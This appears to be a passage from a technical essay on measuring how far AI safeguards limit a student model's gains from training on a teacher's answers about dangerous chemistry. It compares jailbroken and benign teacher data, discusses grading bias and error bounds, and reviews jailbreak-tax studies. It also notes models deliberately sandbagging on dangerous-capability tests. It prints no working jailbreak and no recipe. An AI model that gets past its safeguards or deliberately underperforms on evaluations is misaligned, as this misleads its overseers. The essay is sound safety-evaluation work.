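The rubric is also much noisier, with standard errors of 7 to 10 points across six similar harmless datasets, compared with about 3 for the anchored comparison. The dataset with the highest rubric score, 66.3%, had the lowest anchored score, 30.4%. The safeguard comparison uses anchored comparisons, which are the better choice.

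### Longer answers score higher

Both graders favour long answers, which have more room for keywords and detail. Other judges have the same bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons, averaged over four judges, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a weaker preference for length in human raters (12.9%) than in language models (17.3%) on spoken dialogues.

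Kaunismaa and colleagues plotted score against length for answers written without any length control. On the task where Llama's score rose fastest with length, 1,000 extra characters were associated with a 0.14-point rise on the 0-to-8 scale, which they estimated to be worth about 11 points of PGR. That is nearly two thirds of the 17.2-point gap. Llama's answers to this task averaged about 4,000 characters and Claude's about 8,000. By this estimate, a student that learned only to match Claude's length could have gained 44 points of PGR on the task.

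This is close to a worst case, because the slopes on the other tasks were shallower. The data were also noisy, and some of the slope may reflect quality, since a writer who knows more may give a longer answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides a judge's preference into qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. To correct for length bias, the paper compares answers of similar length.

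The chemistry experiment does much the same. The researchers adjusted each model's instructions until its test answers averaged close to the 6,200-character target, and discarded any answers that missed the target by more than 1,000 characters. This compares what the students can do in the same space. If the jailbroken-data student would otherwise have written more because it had more content to include, the comparison leaves out that advantage.

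The two students' average answer lengths can still differ within the permitted range. If one student's answers averaged 500 characters longer than the other's, the difference could change PGR by 5 or 6 points on the steepest task. Evaluators should publish the average length of each student's graded answers and the share of answers that the filter removed. If a student rarely writes answers of the permitted length, the ones that pass the filter may not be typical of its work.

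### Points or a percentage

B and J can be compared by subtraction or by division:

$$J - B = 50.9 - 33.7 = 17.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

$$\frac{J - B}{J} = \frac{17.2}{50.9} = 33.8\%$$

A reader who sees only "17%" in one summary and "34%" in another could easily think that they describe different experiments.

The figure in points measures capability in units of the distance between Llama and Claude. It is the right figure for comparing the effect of safeguards with other effects on the same scale. For example, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4 Opus as the teacher added 32.3 points to the score of a benign-data student, almost twice the gap attributed to the safeguards. The equation E = G + (U − J) also uses the figure in points, since the method's error is measured in points.

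The percentage answers a different question, how much of the possible gain someone loses by having only harmless answers to train on. It is also easier to compare across experiments with different teachers. On a single task, it equals

$$\frac{m(F_J) - m(F_B)}{m(F_J) - m(W)}$$

which does not contain the teacher's score at all. An error in that score, such as a loss caused by the jailbreak, changes the figure in points but leaves the percentage alone. After averaging over several tasks the cancellation is no longer exact, because the teacher's scores still affect how much each task counts.

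Percentages become misleading when J is small. If B were 2% and J were 4%, the safeguards would appear to remove half of the gain, but the difference would be only two points and probably noise. Publishing B and J lets readers calculate either the percentage or the difference.

### How uncertain the gap is

Kaunismaa and colleagues give B a standard error of 3.6 points but publish none for J. If J's is the same, the standard error of the gap is

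$$\sqrt{3.6^2 + 3.6^2} \approx 5.1$$

and the 95% interval is 17.2 ± 10.0, or roughly 7 to 27 points. The relative reduction has an approximate interval of 17% to 50%. Chance variation in the test answers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the safeguards could be removing anything from a sixth of the gain to half of it. J may also be less certain than B. The standard errors for the different harmless subjects went up to 4.9, and with that value for J the interval would be 5 to 29 points.

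These intervals account for variation in the answers the same two students might give to the same eight tasks, but not for several other sources of error.

Variation between training runs adds uncertainty to the gap. If scores varied between seeds by 4.4 points, as they did in the Greek reasoning experiment, the standard error of the gap would rise to 8.0 points and the interval would widen to about 1 to 33 points.

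Regenerating the data could also change the scores, because running the same procedure again would produce different questions and answers. Neither dataset in the safeguard comparison has a second version, but the harmless datasets provide a little reassurance. In two of the six similar ones, the items were chosen at random, in one case after an extra filter, and the students trained on them scored 33.0% and 33.8%. Those students differed in both data and training, so large variation from either source would probably have pushed their scores further apart, although a single pair can agree by luck.

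The choice of tasks could be the largest source of uncertainty. The published standard error is calculated as if the eight tasks were the only ones of interest, but most readers want to know about dangerous chemistry in general. PGR varies widely between tasks, so a different set of eight could have given a different gap.

An evaluator can allow for this by calculating the gap on each of the eight tasks and treating those gaps as the data. The standard error of the mean gap is then their standard deviation divided by √8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis, in which two models answer the same questions and the evaluator studies the differences.

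The eight gaps are unpublished, but we can roughly estimate their spread from the published standard error. A standard error of 3.6 points on a student's average over eight tasks implies a standard error of about 10 on a typical task. The gap on that task depends on two students' scores, so its standard error is about 14. The eight measured gaps would have a standard deviation of about 14 points even if the true gap were the same on every task. If differences in the true gap raised this to 20, the standard error of the average gap would be 7.1. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval would be the average plus or minus 2.36 standard errors, or about 0 to 34 points.

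| What the calculation allows for | Standard error of the gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in test answers, with J as certain as B | 5.1 | 7 to 27 points |
| The same, with J less certain | 6.1 | 5 to 29 points |
| Variation in test answers and between seeds | 8.0 | 1 to 33 points |
| Variation in test answers and between tasks | 7.1 | 0 to 34 points |

Only the 3.6 used for the first row comes from the safeguard comparison. The second row uses an error from another run, and the last two depend on assumed amounts of variation. Still, they suggest that it is much safer to conclude that safeguards have some effect than that safeguards remove a third of the gain.

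The published error also treats the scores of the teacher and the untrained student as exact. This matters less, because on any task that passes the four-standard-error rule, the standard error of the distance between the two models is at most 25% of that distance. If these errors are independent, averaging over eight tasks reduces them to about 9%, or 1.5 points on a gap of 17.2. Combined with the 5.1 points from the test answers, that raises the standard error only to 5.3 points.

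*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. One cause is counting related measurements as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, notes that allowing for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error. A similar mistake is easy to make with anchored comparisons, because the judge grades each answer several times. Ten grades of one answer are good evidence of how consistent the judge is but little evidence of what the student would write next time, so the evaluator should average them before calculating the error.

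Grading more answers is the cheapest way to narrow the interval, but it reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation in test answers. Beyond a certain point, the money is better spent on adding tasks and training each student again.

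## When the gap is a lower bound and when an upper bound

More tasks and repeated training would make G more precise, but they would not correct a systematic difference between G and E. Such a difference arises if a model consistently learns less, or more, from jailbroken answers than from unsafeguarded ones.

### The error in the gap

Since E = G + (U − J), the error in the measured gap is

$$G - E = J - U$$

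provided that the benign run is sound. When J is below U, G is smaller than E and is a lower bound, meaning that the safeguards hold back at least this much. When J is above U, G is an upper bound, and they hold back at most this much.

Kaunismaa and colleagues illustrate the lower bound with invented scores. Benign data bring the student to 30% (B), jailbroken data bring it to 35% (J), and truly unsafeguarded data would bring it to 50%. The evaluator measures a gap of 5 points when the true effect is 20. J is 15 points too low, which is 30% of the unsafeguarded score but 75% of the true gap.

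They give the example without a general formula, but one follows from the definitions. If L is the number of points by which J falls short of U, the share of the safeguard effect that the evaluator misses is

$$\frac{U - J}{U - B} = \frac{L}{G + L}$$

The same loss therefore hides a larger share of the effect when B is close to J. The table below shows the result if J is 5 points too low, for the gaps from the three harmless datasets compared earlier and for a gap of 5 points.

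| Measured gap (G) | True effect (E) if J is 5 points too low | Share of the effect missed |
|---|---|---|
| 43.5 points | 48.5 points | 10% |
| 17.2 points | 22.2 points | 23% |
| 12.1 points | 17.1 points | 29% |
| 5.0 points | 10.0 points | 50% |

A small gap is therefore the hardest to interpret. The safeguards may have little effect, or the jailbreak may have degraded the answers enough to hide a larger one. The gap can even be negative. If J in the invented example were 28% instead of 35%, G would be −2 points, although the true effect would still be 20 points.

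The bound an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A lower bound is enough to show that safeguards are worth having. Showing that they are weak requires an upper bound, because a small lower bound is compatible with a large effect. The chemistry experiment's main finding, that fine-tuning on harmless answers raises a dangerous skill, needs neither bound because it depends only on B.

### Whether worse answers teach less

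The argument that the gap is a lower bound assumes that the jailbreak makes the teacher's answers worse and that the student learns less from worse answers. How far the first assumption holds depends on the jailbreak and the model. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports losses from zero to 91%, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the loss shrinks as models become more capable. The second assumption does not always hold either.

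The chemistry experiments support this. Kaunismaa and colleagues asked successive Anthropic and OpenAI models about the same harmless chemicals and trained Llama on each model's answers. In both families, every newer teacher produced a better student. But two releases of a model may differ by much more than a jailbroken model differs from an unsafeguarded one, so this is weak evidence about small losses.

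In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad answers directly. They trained a small Gemma model on a larger one's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and replaced a growing share of these with completely flawed solutions, full of invented formulas and false lemmas.

| Share of flawed solutions in the training data | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
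| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The student solved 12% of the problems before any training, so training on the worst data lowered its accuracy. If a jailbreak damaged answers this badly, J would fall well below U.

Ordinary mistakes did less harm. On grade-school word problems, the small Gemma student scored 40% after training on solutions with wrong final answers and 38% after training on solutions with right ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 59% and 58%. To see why, Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's wrong solutions and found that six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with the right answer were fundamentally flawed. A student can learn a lot from sound reasoning that ends in an arithmetic error. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports similar results with other teachers and newer tests,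 where training on reasoning with a wrong final answer remained competitive with training on correct reasoning.

Wrong solutions were clearly worse training data on a harder puzzle, in which the student had to reach a target number using each of a few given numbers exactly once. Three students scored between 16% and 21% after training on wrong solutions, and between 34% and 38% after training on correct ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the puzzle requiring a precise sequence of operations.

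A long laboratory procedure seems more like the puzzle, because one wrong step can ruin it. But the chemistry scores came from a judge that missed about half of the mistakes planted to test it, so a student could copy some of its teacher's errors without losing many points. A jailbreak that made Claude vague or badly wrong would almost certainly lower J, but one that caused occasional mistakes might not change it measurably.

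A student can also learn more from a weaker teacher, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes students that improved as their teachers did, up to a point, and then got worse because the better teachers were harder to imitate. Those students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each piece of text, whereas Llama learned from finished answers.

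Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, studied students that learn from written reasoning, which is closer to the chemistry experiment. They compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one on eleven reasoning tasks where distillation helped. On eight of them they saw signs of a capacity gap, with the smaller teacher doing relatively well for the smallest students. They saw such signs on only two of ten tasks when they compared a teacher that reasoned briefly with one that reasoned at length. When one teacher performed much better than the other, its students were better than or about as good as the other's.

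The effect is therefore real, but it seems unlikely to reverse the sign here. The chemistry student has 70 billion parameters, far more than the students that a weaker teacher helped, and it kept improving with better teachers. If the jailbreak severely damages the answers, G is a lower bound under any reading of this evidence. If the damage is slight, a lower bound is still the best guess, but J and U may be too close to tell which is higher.

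### Questions the jailbroken teacher still refuses

A jailbreak rarely works every time. When a jailbroken teacher refuses a harmful question, the training data lacks an answer that an unsafeguarded teacher would have given.

The missing answers could matter more than a modest drop in quality. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that stronger teachers helped mostly because they had solved more problems. Students were consistently worse when both teachers were restricted to the problems that both had solved.

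An evaluator can replace examples lost to refusals by asking more questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues did this when a teacher refused often, then cut every dataset to the same size. The added examples don't restore the lost subjects, however. A model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which are probably also the most relevant to the test, so 5,000 answers from a jailbroken teacher can cover less of the important material than 5,000 from an unsafeguarded one. J is then too low, and G is again a lower bound.

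Whether the teacher refuses a question depends on how dangerous the question looks, which has no obvious connection with how well the teacher could answer it. So there is no obvious reason to expect refusals to help the student by filtering out mainly the questions the teacher would have answered badly. Publishing the refusal rate for each harmful topic would show how uneven the coverage is.

### A jailbreak that improves the answers

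A jailbreak prompt can improve a model's answers as well as get past its safeguards. On 20 harmless chemistry tasks, Claude scored slightly higher with the jailbreak than without it (2.85 versus 2.75 on the scale from 0 to 8). Kaunismaa and colleagues infer that if the jailbreak also raises scores on the harmful tasks, they are probably overestimating the effect of the safeguards. J would then exceed U, and G would be an upper bound.

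This inference depends on how the imagined unsafeguarded teacher is prompted. Anyone with an unsafeguarded Claude could give it the same text. If the text improves a jailbroken Claude's answers, it should improve an unsafeguarded Claude's answers too, making U at least as high as J. J exceeds U only if the jailbroken teacher gets a helpful prompt that the unsafeguarded teacher does not get.

The problem is the comparison with B, because the benign run did not get the help either. Suppose a teacher writes better recipes for all kinds of baking when its prompt includes a detailed lemon tart recipe, and the safeguards block questions about croissants and similar pastries.

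| Teacher's prompt | Student trained on permitted recipes | Student trained on forbidden recipes from an unsafeguarded teacher | Safeguard effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| With the lemon tart recipe | 34% | 54% | 20 points |

The safeguard effect is 20 points with either prompt. Suppose the jailbreak prompt contains the lemon tart recipe and the jailbreak itself does not lower the score, so J is 54%. An evaluator who collects the permitted recipes with the plain prompt gets a gap of 24 points, four of which come from the lemon tart recipe. An evaluator who adds the same recipe to the prompt for the benign run gets a gap of 20 points.

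The evaluator can fix this by giving both runs the same context. The first step is to find which harmless questions the ordinary safeguarded teacher answers freely. The teacher then answers those questions again with the helpful parts of the jailbreak prompt added, but not the parts meant to overcome refusals. Using the whole jailbreak would match the runs more closely, but it might also lead the teacher to include things in a harmless answer that its safeguards would normally keep out.

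A good prompt may help one subject more than the other. If the lemon tart recipe raised the last student to 56% instead of 54%, the safeguard effect would be 22 points with the recipe and 20 without it. Both figures are correct because the safeguards hold back more from someone who prompts well. The evaluator only needs to use the same kind of prompt throughout.

This may affect the 17.2 points. The jailbreak prompt in the check on harmless tasks included a very detailed worked example on an unrelated biology question. Kaunismaa and colleagues kept that example in the version without the jailbreak, so the difference of 0.10 reflects only the rest of the prompt. Their published standard prompt for collecting answers contains no worked example. If the harmful training answers came from a prompt with the example and the harmless ones did not, the example could have raised J without raising B.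 The measured gap would then be too large, by an amount the check was not designed to detect.

### Errors in the benign run

The analysis so far has taken B to be correct. If it is not, the error has another part. Let B* be the score the student would reach with the most useful answers that the safeguards allow. The safeguard effect is then U − B*, and

$$G - E = (J - U) + (B^* - B)$$

If the benign dataset is weaker than the best available, the last term is positive and the gap is too large. Evaluators can easily make this mistake by missing a better set of harmless questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues expect that untried ways of choosing chemicals could teach the student more. Their strict harmfulness filter also makes the gap too large. If the dataset that scored 38.8% is a fair example of what the safeguards allow, the headline B of 33.7% is 5.1 points too low, and the gap is too large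 by the same amount.

But better harmful questions would raise U too. If a search for better questions would add 5 points on each side, the gap wouldn't change. If it would add more on the harmless side, the measured gap is too large, and in the opposite case it is too small. Nobody has published such a search for the harmful data, so it isn't clear which is true.

Harmful material in the benign dataset raises B, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. This can happen if the evaluator collects harmless answers using a jailbreak or a version of the teacher with weaker safeguards. The effect of harmful material that the safeguards let through still belongs in B.

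### The direction of each error

Evaluators who use a stand-in should state which way it is likely to err. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, guidance for reviews of environmental research, recommends estimating the direction of each bias and its likely size relative to the effect. Where reviewers can't estimate these, it advises them not to make an uninformed guess. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses a stand-in that multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability on harmless ones, and warns that the product may be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions.

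Kaunismaa and colleagues discuss errors in two directions, one when the jailbreak weakens the teacher and the other when it strengthens the teacher. The other rows in this table follow from the definitions of B, J and U.

| Fault | Score affected | Measured gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak degrades the answers | J too low | Usually too small | The student learns from worse examples |
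| The jailbroken teacher refuses some questions | J too low | Too small | The most relevant material is probably missing |
| The jailbreak prompt also improves the answers | J too high relative to B | Too large | The benign run did not get the same help |
| The benign data are weaker than the best available | B too low | Too large | A person limited to permitted answers could do better |
| The harmfulness filter is stricter than the safeguards | B too low | Too large | The filter removes useful answers that anyone could get |
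| Blocked material leaks into the benign data | B too high | Too small | The benign student learns what the safeguards hold back |
| The evaluator removes the test items from the harmful data | J too low under one definition of U | Too small, or correct | It depends on whether U includes those items |

Removing the test items causes no error if the unsafeguarded data would also omit them, but it does if U means everything an unsafeguarded teacher would say, including direct answers about the test items. Suppose a student would score 50% after training on the filtered material and 70% after training on all of it. A jailbroken run that scores 50% is then correct under the first definition and 20 points too low under the second.

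The table omits some weaknesses because they affect J and U equally. One is any gain a student could get from practising on harmful questions with its own answers. G would still equal E, but E would include this gain, which no safeguard on the teacher could prevent.

### The teacher's reference score

B and J also depend on the teacher's own score on the dangerous tasks. A safeguarded Claude would have refused those tasks, so Kaunismaa and colleagues used a jailbreak here too. Their 100% mark is a jailbroken Claude's performance.

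If the jailbreak prevented Claude from doing its best on the test, the 100% mark is too low. B and J are then both too high, and so is the gap between them. The paper does not discuss this, but the size of the error follows from the PGR formula. Every score on a task is multiplied by the same factor,

$$k = \frac{m(S) - m(W)}{m(S') - m(W)}$$

where S is the teacher at its best, S′ is the same teacher under the jailbreak and W is the untrained student.

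For example, on a baking task graded from 0 to 8, the untrained student might score 1.0, the benign-data student 1.6 and the jailbroken-data student 2.0. The teacher could score 4.0 but scores only 3.0 under the jailbreak. Its lead over the untrained student shrinks from 3 points to 2, so k is 3/2, or 1.5.

| Quantity | Teacher scores 4.0 | Teacher scores 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20.0% | 30.0% |
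| J | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Relative reduction, (J − B)/J | 40% | 40% |

The students are the same in both columns, but the gap grows by half, while the relative reduction stays the same.

A weak jailbreak can therefore push the gap in both directions. It lowers J by degrading the training answers, but it also raises both B and J by lowering the reference score. Suppose a student trained on an unsafeguarded teacher's recipes would score 2.05, only slightly above the jailbroken-data student's 2.0. Measured against the teacher's best score, U is 35% and the true effect is 15 points, but the evaluator reports 20. The gap is then an overestimate, even though the jailbreak weakened the teacher.

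The measured gap is still a lower bound if the evaluator states the scale correctly. In raw points, the measured gap is 0.40 and the true effect is 0.45. Dividing both by the jailbroken teacher's lead gives 20 and 22.5 percentage points. The reference score changes the unit but not which of the two is larger. It is a mistake to treat 20 points on the jailbroken teacher's scale as 20% of the distance to an unsafeguarded teacher. Publishing the raw scores of all the models would let readers avoid this mistake.

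### The relative reduction over several tasks

Averaging across tasks weakens the protection that the relative reduction offers, because the jailbreak may reduce the teacher's performance more on some tasks than on others. Suppose there are two tasks. With a correct reference score, B is 20% and J is 40% on the first, a reduction of half, while B is 40% and J is 50% on the second, a reduction of a fifth.

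| k on the two tasks | Average B | Average J | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no error) | 30% | 45.0% | 33% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 45% | 67.5% | 33% |
| 2 and 1 | 40% | 65.0% | 38% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 70.0% | 29% |

If the scores on both tasks grow by the same factor, the reduction stays at 33%. If the scores on one task grow by a larger factor, that task counts for more, and the average reduction moves towards the reduction on that task. The average would also stay the same if the safeguards removed an equal share of J on every task, but there is no reason to expect that.

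The overall figure is a weighted average of the reductions on the separate tasks, so if J is positive on every task, the figure must lie between the smallest and largest reductions. In this example it can't fall below 20% or rise above 50%, however badly the jailbreak hurts the teacher. The 33.8% in the chemistry experiment would be bounded in the same way, but the eight separate reductions would have to be public for anyone to work out the limits.

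A low reference score can also change which tasks count. If a jailbreak shrinks the teacher's lead on a task, that task can fail the four-standard-error rule and be excluded. The excluded tasks would tend to be those on which the jailbreak hurt performance most. The same tasks are excluded for both students, but the average gap changes if the safeguards matter more, or less, on those tasks than on the rest.

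### When the gap bounds nothing

The measured gap is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if J ≤ U and B ≥ B*, and an upper bound only if J ≥ U and B ≤ B*. In either case, the evaluator also has to express G and E on the same scale and allow for sampling error.

If J and B are both too low, the errors have opposite signs, and the gap alone is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true effect. In the invented example from earlier, B is 30%, J is 35% and U is 50%. If the best permitted answers would have brought the student to 38%, the true effect becomes 12 points.

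| Correction | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | 5 points |
| For the jailbreak only | 20 points |
| For the benign data only | −3 points |
| For both | 12 points |

Correcting only one error makes the estimate worse here. The uncorrected gap is off by 7 points. Correcting only for the jailbreak leaves it 8 points too high, and correcting only for the benign data leaves it 15 points too low.

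Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the effect of a treatment without a randomised trial. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 studies of breastfeeding and childhood asthma with several known biases built in. The true risk ratio was 0.51, so breastfeeding roughly halved the risk of asthma. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.73. Correcting for any single bias did not bring the estimate close to the true value, and correcting only for errors in the asthma reports wrongly suggested that breastfeeding greatly increased the risk. Correcting for all the biases together gave about 0.50.

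The simulation is a favourable case, because the researchers knew which biases they had put in. With real data from an Australian study, the joint correction changed the result only slightly. Wijesuriya and colleagues recommend first describing the ideal trial, the one that would answer the question without bias, and then listing every way the actual study differs from it. For safeguards, the ideal comparison uses an unsafeguarded teacher. The evaluator would have to specify how to prompt that teacher, whether the questions cover the test items, and how hard to search for good data on each side. Several of the errors in the earlier table have no definite sign until the evaluator makes those choices.

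An evaluator who can limit the size of each error can still get a useful range. Suppose that J falls short of U by somewhere between zero and L points, and that B falls short of B* by somewhere between zero and s points. Rearranging the formula for the error gives

$$G - s \;\le\; E \;\le\; G + L$$

The lower end assumes that the jailbreak did not lower the student's score and that the benign data were as poor as they could be. The upper end assumes the reverse. In the chemistry experiment, if s is the 5.1-point difference between the two similar harmless datasets, the lower end is 12.1 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the jailbreak lowered the student's score by at most 5 points, the effect is between 12.1 and 22.2 points. If it could have lowered the score by 15, as in the invented example, the upper end rises to 32.2.

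## How much capability a jailbreak costs, and what that does to the estimate

The upper end of that range depends on how many points the jailbreak takes off the student's score. The evaluator can't measure this directly because they don't have the unsafeguarded teacher. Researchers have instead measured the jailbreak tax, which is the fraction of a model's normal performance that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak. The evaluator then has to judge how much of the teacher's loss carries over to the student.

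*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) proposed that jailbreaks generally make models less capable, and tested this in two ways. The first test applied jailbreaks to a model without safeguards, which would answer forbidden questions anyway, so a jailbreak could only change how well it answered. The second applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, jailbreaks that were better at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

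### The check on harmless chemistry

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their jailbreak on the 20 harmless tasks from a chemistry journal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.85 ± 0.04 with the jailbreak and 2.75 ± 0.04 without it. Because of this small rise, they think they may have overestimated the effect of the safeguards.

The evidence for an overestimate is weak. If the ± figures are standard errors, as they are in most of the paper's tables, the standard error of the difference is

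$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.04^2} \approx 0.057$$

and the difference of 0.10 is about 1.8 standard errors. A jailbreak with no effect at all would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.21, so the jailbreak may have done nothing or may have raised Claude's score by up to 8%. The interval leaves almost no room for a loss, which is the more useful result. On harmless chemistry, this jailbreak cost Claude little or nothing that the judge could detect.

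Small differences in the set-up could also account for the 0.10. On the dangerous task where length mattered most, 1,000 extra characters added 0.14 points. At that rate, an average difference of about 700 characters would produce the 0.10, and the length filter allows a difference that large. In another experiment, Claude averaged 2.6 ± 0.1 on tasks from the same journal, 0.15 below its score without the jailbreak here. That gap is larger than the 0.10 difference with the jailbreak, and it might come from the worked example in this check's prompt or from chance.

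The judge missed about half of the planted mistakes, so it might also have missed some carelessness that the jailbreak caused. This would affect the gap less than the estimate of the answers' true quality, because the same judge scored the students.

### Holding back on harmful questions

Harmless tasks cannot reveal a capability loss that occurs only on harmful questions. Claude has no reason to refuse to help with a procedure from a chemistry journal, so the jailbreak had no refusal to overcome in this check. On a question about a weapon, a jailbroken model might agree to answer but leave out steps or keep the quantities vague.

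A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, and notes that methods for detecting sandbagging are underdeveloped. The earlier work shows that a model can sandbag in a way that the check on harmless tasks would miss, but it is not evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so.

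*Propensities Please* (2026) describes one way to test for such behaviour, in which a note presents harmless questions as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The test includes only questions that the same model answered correctly without the note, so a drop in the score would suggest that the model was deliberately underperforming. Some drop would occur by chance, however, because a model that guessed correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. The note also warns that scoring too high will lead to the removal of a capability. A drop could come from that threat rather than from the dangerous-capability label, and a jailbroken Claude answering chemistry questions faces no such threat.

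### Models trained to refuse harmless skills

*The Jailbreak Tax* gets around the missing unsafeguarded model by adding a safeguard to a model that didn't have one. The researchers chose skills with answers they could check, such as school mathematics, and made models refuse to use them. They already knew how well each model did before the change. They then jailbroke the altered model and compared its accuracy with the original. Their formula is

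$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Refusals are left out of $A_J$, so a jailbreak that often fails can still have a low tax. If a model solved 90% of a set of problems originally and 60% of those it answered when jailbroken, the tax would be a third.

The researchers created refusals in three ways. They told some Llama models not to answer questions on a subject, and trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, keeping the numbers and logic the same. Claude refused 92.8% of these problems. The largest Llama model they trained to refuse mathematics, with 70 billion parameters, refused 95.5%.

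Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, or the share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. The worst jailbreak in the main experiment cut that accuracy by 91%, which would leave the model solving fewer than one in ten. A baseline attack that reversed the researchers' change to make the model refuse caused no loss, so that change had not destroyed the skill. The altered models also did about as well as before in subjects they still answered questions about.

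A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks obtained an answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%. In one example, a model correctly calculated the difference between two workers' earnings when the problem was harmless. After a jailbreak got it to answer the harmful version, it explained its reasoning at length but assigned some pay rises to the wrong period and gave 7 instead of 20. An evaluator who has collected 5,000 long, confident answers therefore can't assume that the jailbreak didn't reduce their quality. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a jailbreak a lower score if an expert has to sort its good outputs from its bad ones.

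Harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses. The jailbreak that removed 91% of the Llama model's accuracy on grade-school problems removed more than 80% on the hardest level of competition mathematics. Two of the jailbreaks caused their largest proportional losses on the grade-school problems.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku result covers part of what the chemistry check missed, because the questions triggered the model's own safety training. To make sure that odd wording did not cause the 26% loss in accuracy, the researchers also turned each problem into a harmless but equally strange one, about subjects such as unicorns and magic potions, and used Claude's accuracy on those as the baseline. The loss could include both the effect of the jailbreak and any tendency to reason less carefully about harmful subjects.

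The 26% is still a poor estimate of any capability loss in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it is the largest loss among several jailbreaks and was measured on a smaller model and a different subject. It does show that a Claude model of the same generation can lose a substantial part of its ability when a jailbreak gets it to answer questions it would normally refuse.

### Stronger models lose less

The most recent measurements come from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026. They tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards. For each combination of model, jailbreak and test, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They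 did the same for each model without a jailbreak.

The average loss fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The published accuracies give average losses of 24.3% for Sonnet 4, 18.6% for Sonnet 4.5, 11.8% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. They also give the following losses on each test.

| Test | Accuracy gained by reasoning before answering | Loss, Haiku 4.5 | Loss, Opus 4.6 | Loss, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning |
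|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 1.1 points | 33.0% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Laboratory protocols | 6.8 points | 30.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Virology | 7.5 points | 31.7% | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| DNA cloning problems | 17.2 points | 31.1% | 17.3% | 24.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 24.7 points | 39.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Average | 11.5 points | 33.1% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The second column shows how much the models improve on each test, on average, when they reason before answering. The researchers use this to measure how much reasoning the test requires. The stronger models generally lost more accuracy on tests that required more reasoning, while Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on almost every test. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because there are only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

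The 7.7% average loss depends heavily on the cloning problems. Without them, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 3.5% on average. On the cloning problems, its accuracy without a jailbreak rose from 75.8% with no extended reasoning to 97.0% with maximum reasoning. Under jailbreaks, it rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the gap widened from 13.1 to 23.8 percentage points.

The chemistry tasks require long procedures, so the tests that require more reasoning may be the better guide. But the test about laboratory protocols is closest in subject, and the strongest configuration showed no loss on it. None of the five tests required a model to write a whole procedure.

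The loss of accuracy depended as much on the jailbreak as on the model. The strongest known attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%. Making that attack better at evading the classifiers did not increase this loss. The researchers conclude that when arguing that a model is safe, developers should not assume that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

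They also ran a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on open-ended, multi-step biology tasks. They used a helpful-only version, which did not need a jailbreak to answer, so its score of 58.6% without one gives a proper baseline. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score by 40% on average, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model lost 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer tests.

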